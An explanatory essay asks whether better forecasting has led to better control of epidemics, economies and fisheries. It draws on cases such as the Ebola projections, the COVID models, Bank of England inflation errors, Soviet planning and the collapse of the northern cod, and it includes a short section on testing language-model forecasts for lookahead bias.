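In September 2014, as Ebola spread through West Africa, the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or up to 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. The whole epidemic, which also reached Guinea, ended in 2016 with about 28,000 reported cases, according to Classical WMHT (2026), an American public radio station. The lower projection was about 20 times that number.

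The CDC had also calculated that the epidemic would nearly end by the same date if about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or in safer conditions at home. Communities did isolate the sick and stop touching the dead at funerals, and foreign governments sent help, but some of that help came too late to explain the fall in cases. The New York Times reported in 2015 that nine of the 11 treatment centres the US military built in Liberia never had an Ebola patient. Even a projection that persuades governments to act may do little good if they take months to build what they promised.

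The best-known example is from March 2020, when Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 COVID deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. They also estimated that isolating the sick and shielding the elderly would roughly halve the deaths but leave hospitals overwhelmed. The British government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on the day the report appeared and ordered a lockdown a week later. The report helped to move the government towards suppression, though officials were also watching Italy's hospitals fill up.

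The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed no restrictions, and the government then imposed them. Critics later pointed out that 510,000 people had not died, but the actual death toll can't show how many would have died without restrictions. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique.

Critics can check the assumptions behind such a projection. Ferguson and colleagues assumed an R0 of 2.4 and a death rate of about 0.9% of those infected, and later studies could test both figures. Critics can also question the scenario of no controls and no spontaneous change in behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely. Many people would have stayed at home as hospitals filled, so the figure of 510,000 deaths was never a good estimate of what would happen without a lockdown. It was useful mainly as a warning that mild measures would not be enough.

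### Choosing where to test a vaccine

Companies testing COVID vaccines in 2020 needed to predict where the disease would spread, although their choice of trial sites would hardly affect it. A vaccine trial can't finish until enough participants have caught the disease, so a company wants to run it where infections will be common several months later.

Suppose a trial needs 150 cases among 20,000 people who receive a placebo. Getting enough cases takes 15 weeks if 0.05% of them fall ill each week, but less than four weeks if 0.2% do.

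Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a model called DELPHI that predicted COVID cases in more than 200 areas, with a typical error of about 6% two weeks ahead. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, used its projections to choose sites for the final trial of its single-dose vaccine, a decision that could make the vaccine available sooner. In December 2020 the company cut the planned number of participants from 60,000 to about 40,000 because infections were so common. Nobody can say how much of the reduction was due to the forecasts, because a winter wave was hitting many places at once.

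From May 2020, Austin, Texas, tightened and loosened its COVID precautions according to the number of people entering hospital each day. Meyers and colleagues used simulations to choose the admission thresholds, so that the city would act before intensive care units filled up. The city could then respond to measured admissions without having to forecast each wave.

### Control with little forecasting

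Smallpox eradication depended on finding cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, when the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of people in affected countries. But during an outbreak in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine and tried a method that needed less of it. He relied on missionaries with radios to find villages with smallpox, vaccinated the people around each case, and used knowledge of markets and family ties to guess where the disease would spread next. The outbreak ended with fewer than half of the region's people vaccinated.

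This strategy, ring vaccination, became central to the campaign, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Foege's forecasts were rough guesses about the next few weeks. Smallpox suited the method unusually well because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, it spread fairly slowly, and the vaccine could protect people even a few days after exposure.

In 2015 researchers tested ring vaccination against Ebola in Guinea. When they found a new patient, they listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. They randomly assigned each of these groups, or rings, to receive the vaccine immediately or three weeks later. Starting ten days after assignment, there were no cases among people vaccinated in the immediate rings and 16 cases in the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100%.

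The design removed much of the need to predict where Ebola would spread, because the researchers followed the virus from patient to patient. Another trial, in Liberia, enrolled 1,500 people from the general population, but too few cases were left in the country to show whether its vaccines prevented Ebola.

Contact tracing works without a vaccine, if it is fast enough. Suppose health workers isolate a share f of infected people, and isolation prevents a share s of the infections each would have caused. Then

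R = R0 × (1 − f × s)

To bring R below 1, f must exceed (1 − 1/R0)/s. A longer delay before isolation makes s smaller, so the workers must find more people.

| R0 | Isolation prevents 90% of a person's infections | Prevents 70% | Prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Find 37% of infected people | 48% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 67% | 86% | Impossible |
| 3.5 | 79% | Impossible | Impossible |

Hellewell and colleagues (2020) ran more detailed simulations for COVID-19. With an R0 of 1.5, tracing fewer than half of contacts could control most outbreaks, and the delay between symptoms and isolation mattered most. With an R0 of 2.5, workers had to trace more than 70% of contacts, and with 3.5, more than 90%. If an outbreak with either of these higher values had already reached 40 cases, control was feasible only when almost nobody spread the virus before feeling ill, but in reality many people did.

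Ebola is much easier to trace. *Assessment of Risk to the U.S. Population from the Ebola Disease Outbreak* (2026) notes that 10 to 16 days usually pass between one case and the next, and that people are not known to be infectious before symptoms begin.

Delays in contact tracing can lead to more infections even when forecasting has not failed. In autumn 2020, a spreadsheet in England ran out of rows, and 15,841 positive COVID tests reached contact tracers late. By chance, the error affected some areas more than others. Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared these areas and estimated that the late tracing led to more than 125,000 additional infections, or about eight for each delayed case. The estimate depends on the areas being otherwise comparable.

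### What limited control

Better information would have helped most in early 2020. On 12 March the British government's chief scientific adviser said the country was about four weeks behind Italy, when it was closer to two. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated that locking England down a week earlier could have roughly halved deaths in the first wave. But officials mainly needed to know how many people were already infected, which even an excellent forecaster would have struggled to estimate with so few tests available.

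Early projections did not bring the 2026 Ebola outbreak under control. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola, on 15 May. Three weeks later, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) published three-month projections in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*. The projections combined three possible death tolls as of 24 May with four levels of patient isolation, according to CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). If only 20% of patients were isolated within two days of falling ill, about two thirds of simulations passed 20,000 cases. If 70% were isolated and there had been 50 deaths by 24 May, only about one in 20 simulations passed 10,000 cases.

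WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 4,665 confirmed cases by 12 August, near the end of the three months. We can't tell from this count which scenario was closest, because many infections may have gone unconfirmed and the true level of isolation was uncertain. Still, the advice to isolate patients quickly was sound, but responders couldn't follow it well enough. The outbreak passed 12,000 cases in late November (Euronews 2026, *Ebola outbreak in Congo reaches 12,000 cases*).

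In the Ebola outbreak described in WHO's *Six months on, accessing hard-to-reach communities key to halting Ebola outbreak* (2026), two thirds of confirmed deaths were happening outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were finding infections too late. WHO also reported that delays in paying those workers slowed the response, and it called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle.

Kenya faced the same virus with no better vaccine, but it had only imported cases and could reach the people around them. By 26 October it had released 20 contacts of its first patient after 21 days of monitoring and still had 98 people in quarantine (WHO's *Twenty contacts of Kenya’s first Ebola case released from quarantine*). In mid-November, it was counting down to declaring its outbreak over. Kenya had an easier task, since tracing is far easier at the start of an outbreak, but the comparison suggests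 that access and speed mattered more than foresight.

A vaccine against Bundibugyo might have made up for some of the delay, but the vaccine that worked in Guinea targets a different Ebola virus. WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) announced that vaccines designed specifically for Bundibugyo would be tested during an outbreak for the first time. The first participants received one on 30 November. By then more than 6,000 people had died, according to PBS News' *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026).

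In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a COVID-19 vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. They could do this because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. Testing and manufacturing then took until December. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use. This is strong evidence that understanding can lead to control, but the vaccines depended on understanding the virus's proteins, which did not require predicting the course of the epidemic. A superintelligence could have saved only a few days on Moderna's design, though it might have prepared vaccines for whole families of viruses beforehand or found faster ways to test and make them.

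People also had to accept the vaccine. The health research organisation KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 COVID deaths among American adults between June 2021 and March 2022, when doses were free and plentiful. More accurate forecasts would not have persuaded many of the people who died to get vaccinated unless they trusted the forecaster. An AI advising a health ministry would face the same refusals unless it was also better at persuading people or could offer a treatment they were more willing to take.

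## Have better economic forecasts made economies easier to steer?

Unlike hurricane forecasters, central banks can strongly influence what they forecast, because they can change interest rates at any meeting. When a central bank raises its interest rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. But the full effect can take a year or more, so the bank has to rely on forecasts of the economy over that period. These are much less accurate than weather forecasts for the next week.

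### Missed recessions and missed inflation

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted a recession whenever an economy shrank over a calendar year, which happened 153 times. In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast predicted only five of them, and by October of the recession year it predicted 118.

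Their figures allow a rough test of skill. In April of the year before, forecasters were right about whether a recession was coming in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, or 88%. Someone who never predicted a recession would have been right in 1,153. This test is a little harsh, because a forecaster who sees a 30% chance of recession will still sensibly predict growth. But the growth forecasts made before recessions were also too high, by nearly six percentage points on average.

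The forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical to private ones. Forecasters may have missed recessions because they lacked information, or because they feared looking foolish if they predicted one that didn't come. An and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because forecasters missed booms as well.

Inflation forecasts failed just as widely in 2021 and 2022. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he compared the typical errors in six central banks' year-ahead inflation forecasts.

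| Forecaster | Typical error, 2015–19 (percentage points) | Typical error, spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

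British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the forecasts made in mid-2021. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), for which staff put actual energy prices into the Bank's models, found that those prices explained about half of the error. Other global factors explained most of the rest. Even a perfect model of the British economy would therefore have missed most of the surge, unless the forecaster had also foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the state of global supply chains.

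The errors after the peak are harder to excuse. The Bank kept predicting that inflation and wage growth would fall faster than they did. Its staff think workers won higher pay to make up for higher prices, and that the higher pay then pushed prices up further. They also think firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and wages. A more capable analyst might have spotted this sooner.

### What the Bank of England changed

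Bernanke found that some of the Bank's software was seriously out of date and that staff often had to move results between models by hand. Staff also built each forecast by making small changes to the last one, which could hide a change in how the economy worked. He made 12 recommendations, and the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of them.

The Bank of England has since improved how its models handle energy, updated its estimate of how fast interest rates affect the economy, and begun publishing evaluations of its own errors. It also relies less on a single forecast. In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and no central forecast. The July report included a central forecast again, alongside scenarios.

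Scenarios help a committee choose a policy that would work tolerably well in several possible futures, but they don't make any of those futures easier to predict. In the speech *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, pointed out that the forecast errors from February 2025 to February 2026 were all in the same direction, with inflation lower and the economy weaker than forecast. He partly blamed the Bank's practice of assuming that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets, which has predicted them very poorly. Better analysis can remove consistent errors of this sort. But the Bank's evaluation also found that, over the past decade, neither outside forecasters nor several alternative models would have beaten its forecasts.

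### Testing AI on the economy

Tests of language models on past economic data are flawed because the models may already know what happened. A model trained in 2025 has read about the crash of 2008, so it may "forecast" the crash by recalling it. Researchers often tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date, and Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether this works.

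Researchers gave an AI model the American interest rate, growth and inflation for May 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked it to forecast the interest rate a year later. They then repeated the request with the same figures and instruction but gave the date as February 2030. If the model used only the permitted information, its forecasts should be much the same both times. The researchers did this for 80 dates, with 100 forecasts for each version, and all three of the leading open-weight models they tested failed. A failure could have other causes, such as sensitivity to the date itself, but it makes good results on past data hard to trust.

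*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) found similar evidence in forecasts about companies. Its measure of a Llama model's prior exposure to an outcome was clearly positive for the years covered by the model's training data, then fell to about zero the following year.

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2%. Models trained only on text from before each quarter were no better than chance (50%) at picking the stronger of two quarters, while ordinary models were right 66–83% of the time.

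They then used the models to read Federal Reserve statements and added the results to estimates of current growth and inflation, using only the data available at the time. They found no reliable improvement. The models were small ones from 2024, so this is weak evidence about what the best systems of late 2026 could do. The shortage of data is a more lasting problem. With 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect a difference in accuracy between models only if it was about 9–13% or more. Growth figures come out four times a year, so it might take decades to show that an AI had a real but smaller advantage.

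### Acting late on blurred data

Milton Friedman argued that central banks would often do harm because their actions take effect after "long and variable" lags. He found that in 18 American business cycles, growth in the money supply peaked an average of 16 months before the economy, but the gap ranged from 6 to 29 months. If a central bank doesn't know how long a rate cut will take to work, it may end up stimulating the economy during the next boom.

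In 1953 Friedman had worked out how well timed a policy must be to do any good. Let σ be the typical size of the economy's swings without the policy, p the typical size of the policy's own effect, and r the correlation between the two. Then

variance with the policy = σ² + p² + 2rσp

The policy calms the economy only if r is below −p/(2σ). If the policy's effects are as large as the swings it is meant to offset, r must be below −0.5 for it to help. The best choice of p is −rσ, which reduces the variance by a fraction r². At that size, the policy reduces the typical swing by only 13% if r is −0.5, and by 56% if r is −0.9. Better forecasts can bring r closer to −1 and so give more control over the economy, with the largest gains for a forecaster who is already good.

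Policymakers also don't know exactly where the economy is now. Central banks watch the output gap, how far production is above or below the level the economy can sustain. In the 1970s American officials thought production was far below that level, partly because they hadn't realised that productivity growth had slowed. They kept interest rates low, and inflation rose. The economist Athanasios Orphanides showed that their policy mistake came largely from relying on estimates of the gap that were later revised drastically.

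Orphanides and Simon van Norden found in 2002 that revisions to estimates of the output gap were about as large as the gap itself. This was mainly because it is hard to tell a temporary slump from a lasting slowdown until several more years of data have come in. Corrections to the published statistics were only a minor cause. Better analysis might help a little, but some of the information the bank needs doesn't exist yet when it has to decide.

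### How hard to pull an uncertain lever

In 1967 William Brainard asked what a policymaker should do when she is unsure how strong her lever is. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by g points. Raising the interest rate by x points lowers inflation by kx, but the bank knows only that k has an average of m and a standard deviation of s. Other events will also push inflation up or down by an unpredictable amount, u, which averages zero and is unrelated to k. If the bank wants to make its expected squared miss as small as possible, it has to minimise

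(g − mx)² + s²x² + variance of u

The first term is the part of the job that the bank leaves undone on average. The second is the risk created by the lever itself, which grows with the size of the move. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

−2m(g − mx) + 2s²x = 0

and therefore

x = (g/m) / (1 + s²/m²)

A bank that knew k exactly would raise the rate by g/m. Any uncertainty about k makes the best increase smaller. In the table's invented example, inflation is two points too high (g = 2), and each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point on average (m = 0.5). The table leaves out the variance of u, which is the same in every case.

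| Uncertainty about the lever (s) | Best rate rise (points) | Expected squared miss | Squared miss if the bank ignores the uncertainty and raises by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 16.0 |

Doing nothing gives a squared miss of 4. The full four-point rise is therefore no better when the uncertainty is as large as the average effect, and four times worse when the uncertainty is twice the average effect.

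The variance of u doesn't appear in the formula for x. A bank that learned to predict those other events could allow for them and miss its target by less, but it would have no reason to move interest rates more boldly unless it also learned what effect they have. It could learn this faster by moving rates at random, but few governments would put people out of work for an experiment.

Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank may do better to act more strongly, rather than more cautiously, when it is unsure how long inflation will persist. Brainard also found that a policymaker with several tools whose effects are uncertain should usually use some of each, much as an investor spreads money across several shares.

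### When people react

The behaviour behind an economic statistic can change when policy changes. Robert Lucas made this criticism of economists' models in 1976. Take a made-up economy in which

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy, inflation has varied around 2% for decades, unemployment has averaged 5%, and everyone expects 2% inflation. A statistician finds that unemployment has been half a point lower for each extra point of inflation. The government decides to accept 6% inflation in return for 3% unemployment. This works for a while, but then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

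A better statistician with more data from the same decades would have estimated the same misleading relationship more precisely. She would have needed to know how people form expectations, or to have seen a similar policy tried elsewhere, to predict the failure. The problem is smaller for modest changes that people have seen many times before, such as a quarter-point rise in interest rates.

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made the related point in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The British government had set yearly targets for a broad measure of the money supply since 1976. In 1980 it put targets for several years ahead at the centre of its economic policy, because growth in that measure had seemed to predict inflation. The measure grew far faster than the target, yet inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to about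 5% in 1983. The end of several financial controls had changed what banks did with money, so growth in the measure was no longer a reliable sign of inflation.

Forecasts can also change behaviour. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe how three economists replied in 1954 to Morgenstern's claim that public economic forecasts must fail. The economists showed that if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will come true after people have reacted to it. For example, if growth is 1% plus half the growth a trusted forecaster announces, a forecast of 2% will come true.

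She may not know how people react, though. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when a forecaster keeps updating her model on the latest results. If she first announces 4%, growth is 3%. If she then announces 3%, growth is 2.5%, so her error halves each round. But suppose people react strongly in the opposite direction, so that growth is 5% minus one and a half times the forecast. Then a forecast of 2.2% produces growth of 1.7%, forecasting 1.7% produces 2.45%, and the errors keep growing, even though a forecast of 2% would have come true. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated updating converges when reactions are weak enough.

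Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which the forecaster improves her predictions of the world as it is, from steering, in which she moves the world towards her predictions. Central banks steer on purpose. Alan Taylor says the Bank's published inflation forecast for two to three years ahead often served as unofficial guidance about interest rates. For example, a forecast of inflation below the target suggests that rates will be lower than markets expect.

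Forecasts can also affect economies unintentionally. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that countries were more likely to have recessions and budget problems after the IMF had overestimated their growth. They used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of the optimism from other causes. One plausible explanation is that people and governments borrow against income that never arrives.

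### Rules that need little foresight

These difficulties led many economists to favour simple feedback rules. The best known is the one that the American economist John Taylor published in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first 2 is Taylor's estimate of the normal interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target. If inflation is 4% and production is 1% below its sustainable level, the rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 0.5, or 6.5%. If inflation rises to 5%, the rule gives 8%. The interest rate has to rise by more than inflation does, because otherwise borrowing would become cheaper in real terms just as prices were rising faster.

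The rule needs no forecast. The bank measures inflation and the output gap, sets the rate, then measures again. The bank also needs only a rough idea of how the economy works. When Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams tested rules in several models in 1999, simple rules did well in all of them, while complicated rules tailored to one model could do badly in the others. The response to policy described in the Lucas critique can even help a bank that follows a predictable rule. If workers and firms believe that the bank will respond firmly to inflation, they expect less of it and set wages and prices accordingly.

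A feedback rule still depends on accurate measurements. Overestimating the slack in the economy by six percentage points lowers the rule's interest rate by three. When Orphanides put the figures available in the 1970s into the rule, it produced interest rates close to those the Federal Reserve set, so following it would not have prevented the inflation.

In November 2021 British inflation was 5.1% and the Bank of England's interest rate was 0.1%. Assuming an output gap of zero, Taylor's rule would have put the rate at about 8.7%, well above its later peak of 5.25%. Following the rule would have meant raising rates much sooner, without anyone having to foresee a war. But much of the inflation came from abroad, and raising rates so steeply might have caused a deep recession after energy prices had begun to fall. Central banks therefore treat the rule as a guide and still use forecasts.

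### Better policy or better luck?

The American economy became much calmer from 1984. James Stock and Mark Watson calculated in 2002 that the standard deviation of annual growth had fallen from 2.7 percentage points in 1960–83 to 1.6 in 1984–2001. They attributed 20–30% of the improvement to better policy and another 20–30% to identifiable good luck, such as smaller jumps in commodity prices. They also counted the remaining 40–60% as luck, because economic surprises had become smaller for reasons they couldn't identify. The financial crisis of 2008 and the inflation of 2021–22 fit the view that much of the calm was luck.

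Inflation is a clearer case of control. Under Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve pushed short-term interest rates to nearly 20% in 1981. Inflation fell from more than 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, while unemployment rose to almost 11%. Volcker did this without unusually good forecasts. Interest rates gave him a powerful way to reduce inflation, and he was willing to keep using it despite the rise in unemployment.

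Good control can also make forecasters look less skilled, so low forecast skill does not prove that a system is out of control. Stock and Watson reported in 2007 that errors in forecasts of American inflation had shrunk since the mid-1980s, but that it had become harder to improve on a simple baseline forecast. A central bank could produce this pattern by offsetting the changes in inflation that it foresees, leaving only the unpredictable ones.

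### Calculating a whole economy

Soviet planners tried to control an economy in far more detail than any central bank does, deciding what each factory should make and which materials it should receive. The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich hoped to make these decisions by calculation, using linear programming, a method he invented in 1939. The planner lists every product, resource and way of turning one into another, gives each product a value, and has a computer find the plan with the highest total value.

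The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how much computation this would take. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A good program in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, it would have 12 billion variables.

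Under the best guarantees Shalizi knew of, the number of steps needed to compute a plan grows as the number of variables to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long. If the smaller problem took one second, the larger one would take roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time. Splitting the economy into separate problems would save a great deal, but the parts compete for the same workers and materials. If each part ignores the others, the result starts to resemble firms in a market.

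This obstacle has already shrunk. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song found a method for which the power is about 2.37. On Shalizi's other assumptions, that would cut a thousand years to about five months. The method isn't practical at this scale, but it shows how much a better algorithm can achieve without a faster computer. Real economies are also harder to plan because many costs are fixed. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries. No known method can reliably find the best plan when there are many such costs, though a planner might still find a good one.

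Shalizi treated getting true information as a separate problem. The planner needs to know what every factory can make, and the people who know have reasons to lie. Suppose a factory can make 100 coats a day, its manager earns a bonus for meeting the target, and each year's target is 5% above the previous year's output. If the factory makes 100 coats a day this year, next year's target will be 105, and the manager will miss it and lose his bonus. So he makes 80 a day and reports that this is the most the factory can make. Even a perfect calculation based on his report will underestimate the factory's capacity by 20 coats a day.

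Targets also distort what factories make. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty* argues that a manager judged by quantity should prefer ten million defective products to 9,999,999 excellent ones. Even honest data took a lot of work to prepare. *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

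More capable AI would help most with the computation, by finding better algorithms and good approximate plans. It could also help with some of the information. Unlike any Soviet ministry, an AI could check all the cameras, electricity meters and delivery records that might show that the coat factory stands idle on Fridays. But the manager could also use AI to produce more convincing false records.

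What people want is harder to observe than what a factory can make. Shalizi points out that a plan has to put a value on every product, that people disagree about those values, and that they often discover what they want only after seeing what is on offer. In a market, producers learn what people want from what sells. An AI planner could predict many of these choices from past purchases, but it would still have to put new products in shops to see who bought them.

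## Have better ecological forecasts led to better-managed ecosystems?

Fisheries managers have an easier job than Soviet planners in one respect, because fish don't react to forecasts, whereas people in the Soviet economy did, and misreported their figures to earn bonuses. Fisheries managers also have a powerful tool, since they can limit how much people catch. But they can't see most of the fish, and a catch limit may take years to show its effect.

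### How much can people catch?

In the logistic model, the simplest model of a fish stock,

yearly growth = r × N × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the weight of fish in the sea, K is what that weight would be without fishing, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. A stock adds little weight each year when it is small, because few fish breed, and when it is close to K, because the fish compete for food. Growth is greatest when N is half of K, where it equals rK/4. This amount of growth is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch people can take every year without shrinking the stock.

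A hypothetical fish stock has a carrying capacity (K) of 1 million tonnes and an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 0.4 a year. Its maximum sustainable yield is 100,000 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500,000 tonnes. A manager could let the fleet catch either 100,000 tonnes every year or a fifth of the current stock each year.

| Stock (tonnes) | Yearly growth | Change if the catch is always 100,000 | Change if the catch is a fifth of the stock |
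|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 84,000 | −16,000 | −56,000 |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 300,000 | 84,000 | −16,000 | +24,000 |
| 100,000 | 36,000 | −64,000 | +16,000 |

With the fixed catch, one bad year can push the stock below 500,000 tonnes, and the same catch will then shrink it faster and faster. Taking a fifth of the stock each year brings it back to 500,000 tonnes, whether it starts above or below that level. This is feedback control, which needs a good count but no long forecast. If scientists always think there are twice as many fish as there are, the fleet takes two fifths of the stock each year. The stock then falls from 500,000 tonnes to about 154,000 in ten years and keeps shrinking.

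### The collapse of northern cod

A similar mistake helped destroy one of the world's great fisheries, the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Canada took control of most of these waters in 1977 and aimed to catch about a fifth of the stock each year. Scientists estimated the stock partly from how much cod trawlers caught per hour. As the cod became scarcer, the survivors gathered in dense groups and trawlers with better equipment kept finding them, so catch rates stayed high. The fleet was taking more than twice the intended share.

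Small-boat fishers near the coast complained during the 1980s that their catches were falling. By 1989 government scientists had recognised their error and advised cutting the catch limit by about half, to 125,000 tonnes. The government feared the effect on jobs and set the limit at 235,000. In July 1992 it closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work. It expected the closure to last two years, but didn't reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes.

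Unusually cold water may have made the collapse worse, though scientists still disagree about how much. But the main error was in the count of existing cod, so a better forecasting method using the same count would also have been wrong. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) also point out, in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, that when the evidence supports several estimates, people have a strong short-term incentive to believe the most optimistic one because it allows them to catch more.

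### Stocks that recovered

Many other stocks have done better. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues, 2020) compiled records for stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the usual targets. Regions with less-developed management caught three times as large a share of their stocks and had half the abundance.

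The researchers credit management, which Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* describes as collecting data, assessing the stock, setting limits on fishing and enforcing them. Long-range forecasting isn't on that list. Mora, Myers and colleagues had already concluded in *Management Effectiveness of the World's Marine Fisheries* (2009), from a survey of fisheries experts, that turning scientific advice into policy mattered most. That step failed in Canada in 1989.

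Countries that assess their fish also tend to be richer and better at enforcing laws of all kinds, so we can't attribute all of the difference between regions to the assessments. The recovery is also less certain than it looks from the averages. Britten and colleagues recalculated the global trend in ten reasonable ways, for example by counting every stock equally or by giving large stocks more weight, and found a recovery in six of them.

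They also found that the share of individual stocks that people were fishing too heavily fell from 59% in 1989 to 40% in 2016, but the share below their target size fell only from 57% in 2007 to 48%. Managers have therefore had more success reducing fishing than rebuilding stocks. Stocks take time to regrow, and some may now live in seas that suit them less.

### The forecast trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows how a manager who picks the model with the best forecasts may still set the wrong catch. The invented stock above illustrates why.

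Suppose that each year the manager measures the stock, leaves a chosen amount in the sea to breed, and lets the fleet catch anything above that. The best amount to leave is 500,000 tonnes, because a stock of that size grows most. The manager doesn't know this and has two models to choose from. One, the low model, predicts half the true growth for every stock size. The other, the close model, is nearly right for small stocks but wrongly predicts that growth peaks at 300,000 tonnes.

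| Stock left in the sea (tonnes) | True growth | Gloomy model's forecast | Close model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 84,000 | 42,000 | 85,000 |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |

The close model gives better forecasts in both rows. A manager who trusts it leaves 300,000 tonnes in the sea and catches 84,000 a year, almost exactly as predicted, so nothing seems wrong. A manager who trusts the gloomy model leaves 500,000 tonnes. Each year she finds 600,000 tonnes instead of the predicted 550,000, but she catches 100,000, the most the stock can sustain. The gloomy model underestimates how much the stock grows, but her decision depends only on the stock size at which growth peaks, which the model gets right.

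Boettiger's own examples are computer simulations. In one, a manager has to balance catches of striped bass and herring against the protection of cormorants, seabirds that eat herring. The simulated ecosystem has five species, including three kinds of herring that nobody counts. One model accurately predicted the decline of bass and cormorants, but the best plan according to that model achieved only 38% of the possible benefit. Another model's forecasts were far off, yet its plan achieved almost all of the possible benefit.

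He then tested whether learning from experience would help. The manager started 99% sure of a model that forecast badly but led to the right catch, and updated that belief each year by comparing forecasts with results. After one update she had switched almost completely to a model that forecast better but led to worse catches. Learning reduced the value of the fishery by 58%, or by 32% when she had 42 models to choose from.

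Nobody knows how often this happens in real fisheries, where managers rarely choose a model on forecasts alone. In a 2021 draft of *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger gave two conditions for it: the true model is not among the candidates, and some wrong model leads to the same best policy as the true one. Both are common in ecology. A superintelligence could consider many more models and would probably avoid the simplest versions of the trap. But if the stock has been at 300,000 tonnes for decades, it may not be able to tell from the data how the stock would grow at 500,000, and someone would have to let the stock increase to find out.

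### Policy as an experiment

The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management in the 1970s to deal with this kind of ignorance. Managers list several rival explanations of how the ecosystem works, choose a policy that should produce different results under each, measure what happens and revise the policy. They may allow heavier fishing in one area than in another, or set a lower catch than would be best under any of their models.

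Australian researchers did this in the 1980s on the country's north-west shelf, where valuable fish had become scarce. Keith Sainsbury and his colleagues had four possible explanations. The government closed some areas to trawlers and left others open. Within about five years, these fish had increased in the closed areas and declined in the open ones. This favoured the explanation that trawl nets were destroying the sponges and other seabed life the fish lived among.

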